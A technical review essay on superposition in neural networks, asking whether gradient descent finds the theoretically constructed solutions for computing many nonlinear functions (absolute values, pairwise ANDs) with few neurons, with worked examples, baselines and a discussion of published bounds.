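# Whether gradient descent finds the superposition constructions that theory says are possible

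## What it means for training to find a superposition construction

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and the weights on the connections between them determine what it computes. To make a construction, a theorist writes the weights by hand or draws them from a stated distribution, then proves or tests that the network does its job. Training, the usual way to get weights, starts from random values and runs gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error.

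Since 2024, theorists have constructed weights that let a small network compute far more functions than it has neurons, provided few of its inputs are active at a time. They have also proved limits on how many functions a network of a given size can compute this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that these constructions don't guarantee that training will find such weights.

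### Features, neurons and interference

Most of the networks discussed here have one hidden layer. The input is a list of m numbers, x₁ to xₘ. Each of d hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which sets negative numbers to zero. A linear map, the readout, then combines the d neuron values into the outputs. The width of the network is d, which is also the number of nonlinear operations available, since the ReLU is the only nonlinear step.

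Each input variable is a feature. In a language model, a feature might stand for "this text is in French". In the small experiments that make up most of this subject, it is a boolean or real variable that is zero on most inputs. Some authors limit the number of features that can be nonzero at once to s, while others let each feature be nonzero independently with probability p.

A network represents features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more than two, but with interference, which means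 that one active feature causes an error in the output for another.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, where two boolean features, each active with probability p, are stored in the single number h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂. These outputs are exact unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both outputs are wrongly zero. That happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected error is 2p². Using h only for x₁ and always outputting zero for x₂ gives an expected error of p, so sharing h has the lower error for any p below one half. At p = 0.02, sharing gives an expected error of 0.0008 instead of 0.02, which is 25 times lower.

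In this example the features share storage, but each still has its own output ReLU. Computation in superposition also requires the functions to share ReLUs, so that the layer computes more nonlinear functions of its sparse inputs than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained an early example, a network that computes absolute values. A cleaner example is computing the logical AND of pairs of boolean features, a task that *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) made central to the theory.

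One neuron can compute one AND exactly, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose instead that ten neurons all take input from x₁ and x₂, and that each also takes input from its own small random set of other features. The readout for "x₁ AND x₂" is the average of the ten neurons. With a bias of −1, a neuron stays at zero until at least two of its inputs are on. If only x₁ and x₂ are on, all ten neurons output 1, so the readout is correctly 1. If x₃ and x₄ are on instead, only the neurons that take input from both respond. If one of the ten does, the readout is 0.1 instead of 0. Accepting this small error lets the same neurons also help compute x₃ AND x₄, and the ANDs of many other pairs.

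### The naive solution

The naive solution assigns each of d neurons to one function, computing d functions exactly and ignoring the rest. It is the natural baseline because no neuron is shared between functions. A network's loss is evidence of superposition only if it is lower than the naive solution's.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) calculates the baseline for a network with 50 neurons that must output the ReLU of each of 100 features. An active feature is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an expected loss of 1/6, the average of ReLU(x)² over that range. The naive solution computes half the features exactly and ignores the rest, so its loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. More generally, the naive loss is the loss from ignoring a function times the share of functions left without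 a neuron.

A slightly better baseline still shares no neurons between features, but adds a constant offset to the outputs it would otherwise ignore, so that they are right on average. In *Compressed Computation under $\mathcal{L}^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) find that this lowers the loss by about 7 per cent on the same task with p = 0.02.

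A claim of superposition based on loss requires a network to beat the baseline, but that isn't sufficient, because flawed training targets can also produce the advantage. Bhagat and colleagues examined a network that beat the baseline and found that its training targets contained an unintended term, a faint linear mixture of the other inputs. When they removed that term, the advantage disappeared.

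### Why gradient descent might miss a construction

Suppose good weights exist and gradient descent ends up somewhere else. There are two quite different explanations, and it matters which is true.

One reason training can miss a construction is that it gets stuck at weights with a higher loss. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and can stop in a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss even though much better weights lie further away. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) documents this for networks trained to imitate another ReLU network of the same size. Copying the other network's weights would give a perfect solution, yet for sizes from 6 to 20 neurons the loss has poor local minima. In the experiments, gradient descent fell into them with a probability that seemed to approach 1 as the networks grew. Adding one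 spare neuron made such minima much rarer, and with two or more the experiments found none.

Later work also shows that gradient descent can fail to reach good weights. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) shows for a closely related problem that the local minima attract gradient descent, and that extra neurons make the best solutions easier to reach. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) proves that for a large class of one-dimensional data, gradient descent will very probably find only a bad local minimum, where the network in effect performs linear regression even though the target may not be linear. These results don't establish that gradient descent fails in superposition tasks, where neurons are scarce by design and there are no spare ones.

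The other explanation is that the construction has a higher training loss than some simpler solution. In that case gradient descent is working properly when it does not find the construction, and a better optimiser would not help.

In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied a close parallel to the scarce-neuron case. They fitted a "student" network to a "teacher" with more neurons, using squared error, and tested whether each student neuron would copy one teacher neuron or blend several. With the smooth erf function in place of the ReLU, and fewer than about 0.46 student neurons per teacher neuron, all but one of the student neurons each copied a single teacher neuron, and the last averaged the remainder. Above a ratio of about 0.6, every student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron.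 ReLU networks behaved similarly. For erf, they also proved that copying with all neurons but one is the best of the copy-and-average arrangements they considered, so at the smaller widths training found the best arrangement in that family. These results look much like the naive solution, but the inputs were Gaussian and so practically never zero, and sharing neurons has little benefit when features interfere on every input.

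For sparse inputs, the most suggestive evidence comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained the network with 50 neurons and 100 features twice, changing only the loss. Under L2 loss, the mean square of the output error, it learned half the functions and ignored the rest. Under L4 loss, the mean fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, so 50 neurons were enough for a shared solution and gradient descent could find one. This suggests that the L2 loss is why the first run didn't find a shared solution, but doesn't quite prove it, because changing the loss also changes the path that training takes. Computing the L2 loss of both sets of weights over all outputs would show whether training under L2 failed to reach a better solution or the shared solution is simply worse under that loss.

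### Worst-case error and average loss

Why would a provably good network have a bad loss? Because the proofs and the training usually measure different things.

Hänni and colleagues require every output to be within a tolerance ε of its correct value on every input with at most s active features. They want this worst-case guarantee so that later layers can use the results. They show that if a readout separates "on" from "off" by only an arbitrarily thin margin, there may be no further layer from which the AND of two such features can be recovered. Gradient descent cannot work with a hard tolerance, because whether an error is inside or outside the limit gives no slope to follow. It minimises an average over sampled inputs instead.

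A network can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Storing the two features in one number gives a tiny average error when p is small, but when both features are active, each answer is off by 1, the largest possible error for a boolean answer.

In the reverse case, a construction can meet its worst-case error bound and still have a higher squared error than a network that outputs zero for everything. Suppose the task is to compute the AND of every pair of 100 boolean features, which makes 4,950 outputs. If two features are active, exactly one output should be 1. A construction that guarantees an error of at most 0.05, and is off by that much on every output, has a total squared error (L2) of about 12.4. The all-zero network makes a single error of size 1, so its total is 1. With fourth powers (L4), the construction's total falls to about 0.03, while the all-zero network's stays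 at 1. To do better than the all-zero network on this input, the construction needs errors below about 0.014 under L2 but only below about 0.12 under L4. Real constructions err by less than their tolerance on most outputs, so the example exaggerates the gap. Still, it shows how many small errors can outweigh one large one under L2, and why higher powers bring an average closer to a worst-case measure.

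Like the exponent, the weight given to the rare true ANDs matters, because nearly all ANDs are false on any given input. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on this task and weighted the errors so that pairs with zero, one and two active features would contribute equally to the loss in expectation.

### Three outcomes and three yardsticks

Training on such a task can end in broadly three ways. It may produce the theorists' construction, or something close to it. It may produce a different mechanism that also shares neurons among functions. For example, Newgas found a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output, whereas the main construction of Hänni and colleagues connects each input to only a small share of the neurons. Finally, training may produce a simpler solution that doesn't share neurons, such as the naive solution that Ferreira da Silva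 and Heimersheim obtained under L2.

Whether training tends to produce sparse codes or dense circuits matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs. They should look for small, overlapping sets of neurons if the codes are sparse, but no small set of neurons will contain a function if the circuits are dense. More immediately, researchers developing methods to decompose a network's weights into meaningful parts need trained networks with a known answer to test them on. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say the 50-neuron network was originally meant for this. A toy network that doesn't compute in superposition is a poor test of whether a method can untangle superposition.

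How close a trained network comes to a construction depends on whether we compare the number of neurons it needs to reach a fixed error, its error at a fixed width, or the mechanism it uses. Most of the theorems bound the number of neurons, but these bounds describe growth as the number of features becomes very large and leave constants unspecified, so a single run with 100 features can hardly confirm or refute them. Error at a fixed width is much easier to measure.

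Whether a network uses the same mechanism as a construction is a separate question from whether it has low error or a worst-case guarantee. Newgas estimates that the dense circuit has lower error than the sparse construction when few inputs are active, even though its mechanism is different. The L4 network's weights do resemble the sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, but its outputs systematically fall short of the true values. Its task also involves real numbers where theirs is boolean, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the resemblance does not establish the worst-case guarantee.

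A neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition. Rotating the directions of two features on two neurons by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition. An accurate readout can also be misleading, because Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide hidden layer with random, untrained weights already allows a suitable readout to recover the AND of every pair of features. To show that training found a mechanism in the hidden layer, one needs to show that the trained layer does something it did not do at its random initialization.

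## The absolute-value networks of 2022

Two years before the first constructions, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out whether a network could compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They began with a network that had to reproduce ten input features through a hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron served a single feature. When features were active at most 4 per cent of the time, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. Hobbhahn repeated the experiment in *More findings on memorization and double descent* and got basically the same results.

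Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this experiment was a flawed test of computation. Copying a number doesn't require a nonlinearity, so the ReLUs only got in the way. If the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. They needed a task that no linear network can do, so they chose the absolute value.

### The task and the network

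Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. For every feature xᵢ the network has to output |xᵢ|. The hidden layer has no bias, but the output has both a bias and a ReLU of its own:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ are separate matrices of trained weights. The loss is the squared error, with the error on feature i multiplied by an importance Iᵢ.

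Two hidden neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is 0.7, the first neuron gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. If x is −0.7, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Elhage and colleagues found that training a network with three features and six neurons produced this arrangement, with one pair of neurons for each feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports on networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons. If features don't share neurons, 40 neurons are enough for 20 absolute values, so the naive solution computes the 20 most important and ignores the other 80. Importance fell by a fifth from each feature to the next (Iᵢ = 0.8ⁱ), which gives the first 20 features about 98.8 per cent of the total weight. The naive solution's loss is therefore only about 1.2 per cent of the loss of a network that always outputs zero. By the fiftieth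 feature, importance is less than a fifty-thousandth of the first feature's, so most of the 100 functions hardly affect the loss.

### What happened as inputs became sparser

Each neuron responded to one feature at p = 1, where every feature is active on every input, and at p = 0.3. At p = 0.1, a few neurons responded to more than one feature. At p = 0.03, a small number of neurons each responded to many features, all of low importance. There were more such neurons at p = 0.01, and at p = 0.001 every neuron responded to many features. At that value of p, about 90 per cent of inputs are entirely zero, and about one in 200 has two or more active features.

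It makes sense that sharing began among the unimportant features. An error in the first feature's output raises the loss about 87 times as much as an equal error in the twenty-first's. If an unimportant feature shared an important feature's neurons, the interference would therefore raise the loss much more than representing the unimportant feature would lower it. At p = 0.01 the same network contained both kinds of neuron, and the neurons for the most important features mostly served only those features.

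Many neurons also had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Elhage and colleagues noticed a resemblance to language models, where a neuron's strongest activations often have an obvious common theme and its weaker ones don't, but they described the resemblance as only suggestive.

### The asymmetric motif

To explain how features can share neurons, *Toy Models of Superposition* examined a network with only a little sharing. Most of its weights computed absolute values in the ordinary way, with two neurons per feature. A few neurons followed a different pattern, called asymmetric superposition in the paper, which occurred twice.

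The obvious way for two features to share a neuron is to have it compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and send that value, unchanged, to outputs 1 and 2. Output 1 is then correct for positive x₁, and output 2 for negative x₂, as long as the other input is zero. But each feature also interferes with the other at full strength. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, output 2 is 1 when it should be 0, and when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, output 1 has the same error.

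The trained network used unequal weights instead. In the example that Elhage and colleagues give, the input weights are 2 and −½, and the output weights are the reciprocals of their absolute values, ½ and 2. When x₁ = 1, the neuron's value is 2, which gives a correct 1 at output 1 and an error of 4 at output 2. When x₂ = −1, the neuron's value is ½, which gives a correct 1 at output 2 and an error of ¼ at output 1. Compared with equal weights, this reduces the second feature's interference with the first but greatly increases the first feature's interference with the second.

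On its own, that would increase the loss, since under squared error a single error of 4 adds more than two errors of 1. A second neuron makes it worthwhile by switching on when x₁ is positive and pushing output 2 down hard. Pushing too hard does little harm, because the output ReLU turns any negative total into zero. Elhage and colleagues describe this as converting positive interference, which can greatly increase the loss, into negative interference, which mostly doesn't.

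If the second neuron did nothing else, the pair would save nothing, because two separate neurons could compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) exactly. There is a gain only if the inhibiting neuron also works for another feature. Here is a small example with made-up weights, built on the published pattern:

- Neuron 1 computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂). It feeds output 1 with weight ½ and output 2 with weight 2.
- Neuron 2 computes ReLU(¼x₁ + x₃). It feeds output 3 with weight 1 and output 2 with weight −16.

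The three outputs should be ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₂) and ReLU(x₃). Other neurons would have to handle the opposite signs.

| The one active input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons now compute three functions with two errors of 0.25, which give a total squared error of 0.125 over the three rows. The naive solution has to leave out one function, which gives a squared error of 1.

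The example also shows why this works only when few inputs are active. If x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1 at the same time, output 2 receives 1 − 16 = −15, which the output ReLU turns into 0 when the correct value is 1. Without the output ReLU, x₃ = 1 alone would make output 2 equal −16 instead of 0, a squared error of 256.

The motif doesn't account for every weight in the trained network. Elhage and colleagues believed the remaining weights acted as small biases that apply only on certain inputs. They also didn't show that the motif explains the very sparse networks, where every neuron served many features.

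### What the experiment could and could not show

The loss was ordinary squared error with importance weights, and no term in it rewarded sharing neurons. Gradient descent started from random weights, with no code or motif built in. It still found solutions with shared neurons once the inputs were sparse enough, on a task the network could not do without its hidden ReLUs. This rules out the view that gradient descent never finds such solutions or that squared error always prevents them. The 50-neuron networks that later settled on the naive solution under squared error had linear outputs, so they had no output ReLU to discard negative interference.

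It is much less clear how much the networks gained. The evidence consists mainly of plots of weights, and Elhage and colleagues judged by eye how many features each neuron served. They say that the sparse networks represent more features than there are neurons and usefully approximate the absolute values, but they don't list the error for each feature, so readers can't count how many of the 100 functions a network computed well.

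They considered using the loss to measure the benefit of superposition, but explained that this is awkward because superposition appeared when they made the inputs sparser. That changes the task, so losses at different values of p aren't comparable. They could still have compared a trained network with the naive solution at the same p, but they published no such comparison. With these importance weights, the difference would have been small in absolute terms, since the naive solution leaves only about 1.2 per cent of the all-zero loss.

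There was also no theory to compare the results with, so in 2022 nobody could tell whether a trained network with 40 neurons was close to the best possible or far from it. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a limit from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Under this limit, in the notation used here, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to −mp log p. But the limit applies to how many features a layer can store and later recover, not to how many functions it can compute. As late as 2024, Adler and Shavit wrote in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that existing work had concentrated on how networks represent features.

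Elhage and colleagues left open whether the absolute value was "representative of computation in superposition generally, or idiosyncratic". There is some reason to suspect it is idiosyncratic. Each output depends on a single input, so the number of functions grows only as fast as the number of features. If a network instead computes the AND of every pair of features, the number of functions grows roughly as the square of the number of features, and the network has to combine features as well as keep them apart.

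It is also unclear how reliably training finds these solutions. Elhage and colleagues say that the absolute-value network learns more easily with more neurons, and that they chose 100 and 40 partly to keep the plots readable. Several outside researchers replicated other experiments from the paper, but none of them mentions the absolute-value networks in the comments that appear alongside it.

### Which trained network came first?

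In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote that until very recently there had been no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training. They name one exception, Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), which describes a network that learned a binary code for reporting which of its inputs are active. Gibson does not claim to be first. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a paper on the geometry of trained codes, begins its history of such networks in 2025. But Shi and colleagues, in their survey of September 2026, count the absolute-value network as a trained example.

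Part of the disagreement is over what counts as computation in superposition. For Elhage and colleagues, it meant doing a nonlinear computation on features that share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim require a layer to compute more nonlinear functions than it has dimensions. Hänni and colleagues were stricter still, and in 2024 described the earlier models as involving almost no computation. Newgas also considered the computation in earlier toy setups largely trivial.

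None of these definitions makes the 2026 networks the first. The absolute-value networks qualify under the 2022 definition. They appear to qualify under the 2026 definition too, because the absolute value is nonlinear and the sparsest networks spread more features over the hidden layer than it had neurons. If a function of one input is too trivial to count, neither the 2022 nor the 2026 networks qualify, because each of their outputs concerns a single input. The earliest examples would then be networks trained on logical functions of several inputs, such as the dense circuit that Newgas found in 2025.

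One of two better arguments for the 2026 claim is that the 2022 network has 100 ReLUs at its outputs in addition to its 40 hidden neurons. Counting both, it has 140 nonlinear units for 100 functions, so it no longer computes more functions than it has units. But it seems fair to count only the hidden layer, because an output ReLU can't produce an absolute value from a linear function of the inputs. Its output can only rise or only fall as x increases, and the absolute value does both. The hidden neurons have to produce the change in direction, while the output ReLUs reduce the interference.

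The other, stronger argument is about evidence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim weighted all 100 functions equally, measured the error on each, and compared the network with baselines that share no neurons. Elhage and colleagues never published the numbers needed to settle whether the 2022 networks meet this standard, so anyone who requires it can reasonably exclude those networks as examples of computation in superposition.

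That is a higher standard of proof, though, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's claim didn't include it. They cite the 2022 paper for the general idea of superposition and don't discuss its absolute-value networks. Their statement that no trained examples existed until very recently is wrong as written. The milder version in their abstract, that there are few toy models of computation in superposition arising through training, is true.

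## The constructions and limits proved from 2024 on

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni began developing the missing theory in 2024 by asking how few neurons a single layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of m boolean inputs when only a few inputs are on at a time. Later that year, Hänni and colleagues turned the answer into a series of theorems. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds for a closely related task.

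### Computing every AND with random connections

The universal-AND task has m inputs and m(m − 1)/2 outputs. A network with one neuron for each pair of inputs uses 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs and 499,500 for 1,000.

The sparse construction needs far fewer. It generalises the earlier example of ten neurons that all took input from x₁ and x₂. Each input connects to each neuron with a small probability q, and every connection has a weight of 1. As before, every neuron has a bias of −1, and the readout for a pair averages the neurons that take input from both. A given neuron takes input from both with probability q², so there are about dq² of these shared neurons.

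Errors come from the other active inputs. Suppose that t inputs besides x₁ and x₂ are on.

- If x₁ and x₂ are both on, each shared neuron has the value 1, plus 1 for every other active input that connects to it. The readout averages 1 + tq, when it should be 1.
- If only one of them is on, it cancels the bias, and each shared neuron counts the other active inputs that connect to it. The readout averages tq, when it should be 0.
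- If neither is on, a shared neuron stays at zero unless at least two other active inputs connect to it. The readout averages roughly t²q²/2, which is much smaller.

All these errors are positive, so the construction can give false positives for an AND but never false negatives. To keep the average error near ε with s active inputs, q must be about ε/s. For each pair to share N neurons, dq² must equal N, which gives a width of d = Ns²/ε².

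The number of inputs, m, does not appear in that formula. It matters only because more inputs make more pairs, which raises the chance that the random connections work badly for at least one pair. The probability of this for any one pair falls exponentially as N grows, so N only has to grow as a power of log m. Hänni and colleagues set q to (log m)²/√d, which makes N about (log m)⁴. They prove that, for a fixed s and a large enough m, a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every output within ε of its correct value on every input with at most s active features.

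### A worked example

With m = 100 inputs, d = 1,000 neurons, s = 3 active inputs and q = 0.1, each input connects to about 100 neurons, each neuron receives about 10 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 10 neurons. The readout for "x₁ AND x₂" behaves as follows.

| Active inputs | Correct output | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1.1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₄ | 0 | 0.2 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 0 | 0.03 |

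The averages look good, but individual pairs vary. If x₁ and x₂ share exactly ten neurons, the readout in the second row reaches 0.5 or more in about 4 per cent of cases. A given pair has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of sharing no neurons, but there are 4,950 pairs, so roughly one random draw in five leaves at least one pair with no shared neurons to average over.

With 1,000 inputs and the same 1,000 neurons, the average readouts don't change, although the layer now computes 499,500 functions instead of 4,950. About 22 pairs will share no neurons, but doubling the width to 2,000 reduces the expected number to below 0.001. So a layer can compute a hundred times as many functions with only a modest increase in width if the interference stays the same. Reducing the interference takes more width, since halving q while each pair still shares ten neurons on average requires four times as many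 neurons.

The width in the theorem is much larger than this because it has to be enough for the worst pair on the worst input. At m = 1,000, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million, ten times the width needed to give each pair its own neuron. If we ignore the unstated constants and the division by ε², the formula gives less than one neuron per pair only beyond roughly 10,000 inputs.

As a solution to a training problem with squared-error loss, the construction in this example would do worse than a network that always outputs zero. Suppose every pair of inputs in the 100-input network shares exactly ten neurons. With three active inputs, the construction's expected squared error, summed over all 4,950 outputs, is about 35. The network that always outputs zero has an error of 3, because it misses three true ANDs. Just over half of the construction's error comes from the 4,656 outputs for which neither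 input is on, even though the average readout there is only 0.03.

With fourth powers, the totals are about 2.9 for the construction and 3 for the all-zero network. Fitting the readout to data instead of taking averages would reduce the construction's error, perhaps by a lot. But with the published readout, these weights are a poor solution under L2 loss at this size, so there is no reason to expect gradient descent to settle on them.

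### Random weights that nobody chose

An untrained layer with Gaussian weights and no biases also allows accurate readouts, which Hänni and colleagues construct in their proof. The readout for the pair x₁ and x₂ adds the values of the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign, subtracts the values of the rest, and rescales the result.

If only x₁ is on, the two groups have the same average value and cancel. If only x₁ and x₂ are on, the groups differ. With weights of standard deviation 1, neurons whose signs agree average about 0.80 and the others about 0.33. Further active inputs add noise, which averages out as the layer gets wider. A width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is again enough.

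This is a dense circuit, like the one that Newgas found by training.

Hänni and colleagues present this result as theoretical evidence that networks can learn to represent many ANDs from a standard random initialization. But training may change the hidden layer, and neither this theorem nor the other constructions and bounds prove anything about what gradient descent will find.

### Inputs that are already in superposition

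So far each input has had its own coordinate, but a layer inside a deep network usually receives its inputs in superposition, as d numbers that encode m > d features. Hänni and colleagues adapt the sparse construction by estimating each feature from these d numbers and feeding the estimates to the same random connections. Both steps are linear, so they can be combined into one weight matrix.

The estimates contain errors even for features that are off. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so when a few features are active, each estimate is wrong by roughly that much. A neuron that takes input from qm features adds up qm such errors, but their signs are random, so the total grows only as the square root of their number, to about √(qm/d). With q near 1/√d, the total stays below 1 only if m is less than about d^(3/2), which means d must be greater than about m^(2/3).

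For a million features, that means about 10,000 neurons, ignoring logarithms. Each neuron then takes input from about 10,000 features, each with an error of about 0.01, so the total noise is about 1, as large as the signal.

Hänni and colleagues give m^(2/3) in their abstract, but the theorem in the body has √m. The calculation above suggests that √m is too small for the sparse construction. With a million features and 1,000 neurons, the noise in each neuron would be more than five times the signal.

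Still, a corollary in the same paper shows that a layer with random Gaussian weights can do the task with far fewer than m^(2/3) neurons. If exactly s features are active, a layer of width d has a readout for every AND with an error of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, even when m is as large as any fixed power of d. The Gaussian neurons avoid the noise because they don't add up thousands of separate estimates. Each neuron's input depends only on the active features, and the random weights act differently on each of their directions.

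Storing features in a form from which ANDs can be read takes surprisingly few dimensions. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the number for random codes and random inputs, including the constants that earlier theorems leave out. They give every AND its own threshold unit, so they count the dimensions of the stored vector, not the hidden neurons. When the number of active features, s, grows much more slowly than any power of the total number of features, m, the required number of dimensions is between 2s log m and 16s log m. For a million features with ten active, the highest figure from any of their formulas is about 2,600 dimensions.

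Where the answer falls in that range depends partly on the error criterion, which can double the network size that theory calls for. With the threshold fixed halfway between one active input and two, storing the features takes 8s log m dimensions if all outputs must be correct with probability close to 1, and 16s log m if the expected number of wrong outputs must go to zero. The second criterion is stricter because the ANDs share features, so a rare unlucky draw makes many of them wrong at once and raises the average. Choosing the best threshold reduces the two figures to 2s log m and 4s log m.

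### Error correction for deep networks

One layer can compute more than pairwise ANDs. A bias of −(n − 1) instead of −1 makes a neuron respond only when at least n of its inputs are on, which gives ANDs of n inputs. Other boolean functions are weighted sums of ANDs. For example, "x₁ or x₂ but not both" equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Hänni and colleagues use this to compute a circuit of several logical steps in a single layer, but the required width grows exponentially with the number of steps.

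Using one layer per step avoids that growth, but each layer receives the previous layer's errors and adds its own, and the total error can grow exponentially over many layers.

The solution is to insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It estimates every feature, writes each one with random signs onto its own random set of neurons, and then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number. A pair of ReLUs can do the rounding between 0 and 1:

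3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. Shifted copies extend the staircase to the whole numbers from −2 to 2.

Rounding completely removes a neuron's noise if the noise is below 1/3. It can fail when the errors from many inactive features add up to more than 1/3, which is why the limit of about d^(3/2) features applies here too. Rounding can also fail when three or more active features share a neuron and their sum exceeds 2, but this affects very few neurons when few inputs are active.

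Hänni and colleagues alternate the two kinds of layer to run a boolean circuit with m values at each step on a network of width m^(2/3)s², up to logarithmic factors. The network has twice as many layers as the circuit has steps. The guarantee covers all but a negligible share of the inputs that turn on at most s values at every step, including intermediate ones.

### A lower bound from counting

Adler and Shavit study the task of computing a chosen list of m′ ANDs and outputting the results in a chosen order. A single architecture must be able to compute any such list with the right parameters. The inputs and outputs of each layer are in superposition.

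Their lower bound comes from counting the possible lists. If two different lists had the same parameters, the network would behave identically for both and be wrong for at least one, so it needs at least as many parameter settings as there are lists. Even with a single set of m′ pairs, the outputs can come in m′! orders. Since b bits allow 2ᵇ settings, for almost all lists the parameters must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. For 1,000 ANDs this is about 8,500 bits.

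The argument still holds if the network may be wrong on up to a share ε of the inputs, where ε is less than a half. Adler and Shavit select a large group of lists, any two of which give different outputs on more than a share 2ε of the inputs. A faulty network's outputs are then still closer to those of its own list than to those of any other in the group, so its parameters must identify the list, much as an error-correcting code recovers a damaged message. Each test input makes exactly one of the listed ANDs true, because on ordinary inputs with two active features, a network that always outputs zero could be right nearly all the time without any parameters.

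To get from parameters to neurons, Adler and Shavit assume square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per parameter. A d × d matrix has d² parameters, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, a layer of d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d functions from such a list, far fewer than the number of features it can store, which can be exponential in d.

This proof relies heavily on the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, and the list contains at most half of all possible pairs, the bound for networks with errors falls to order m′ bits.

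### A construction that nearly reaches the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs exactly, with about √m′ log m′ neurons and m′(log m′)² parameters. (The abstract gives a slightly smaller neuron count, which would match the lower bound.) Ignoring constants, this construction needs about 14,000 neurons for a million ANDs, compared with a lower bound of about 3,700.

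In the simplest case, the construction gives every AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The layer recovers the individual inputs from their compressed form, then sends both inputs of an AND to all the neurons in its channel. With a bias of −1, these neurons activate only if both inputs are on. The readout averages over the channel, and the next step compresses the results and rounds off the remaining noise.

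Hänni and colleagues instead assign each input a random set of neurons and read the AND of two inputs from the neurons that their sets share. Output channels work well for inputs that appear in few ANDs, but an input that appears in many would activate a channel for each one and cause interference throughout the layer.

Adler and Shavit therefore divide the inputs by how many ANDs each appears in, with the boundary at m′^(1/4). For a list of 10,000 ANDs, an input is "light" if it appears in at most 10 and "heavy" otherwise. Pairs of light inputs get output channels, and pairs of heavy inputs use overlapping input channels. A third method handles mixed pairs, with an extra gate that detects when two heavy inputs are on together. In the universal-AND task, every input appears in m − 1 outputs, so all the inputs are heavy unless m is very small. Output channels matter more when networks are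 trained on particular formulas. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later reported finding them in that setting and called them feature channel coding.

The main construction assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2ᵛ log m, so even five would require many more neurons. Some limit on active inputs is probably unavoidable. Ryan Williams pointed out to Adler and Shavit that if a single layer could compute such lists without a limit, even with only slight superposition, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory about the time needed to find a perpendicular pair among many vectors.

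### Why universal-AND can need fewer neurons

The two sets of results seem at first to contradict each other. The universal-AND task has m′ ≈ m²/2 outputs, so a lower bound of √(m′ log m′) would require more than about 0.7m neurons, but the construction by Hänni and colleagues uses only a power of log m.

Adler and Shavit note after their first theorem that the lower bound applies to a class of functions, not to any single member of it. Most lists need long descriptions, but a particular list may have a short one, as a string of a million zeros does. Universal-AND always has the same outputs in the same order, so its weights don't have to encode a choice of outputs, and a short program with a fixed random seed could generate all the weights.

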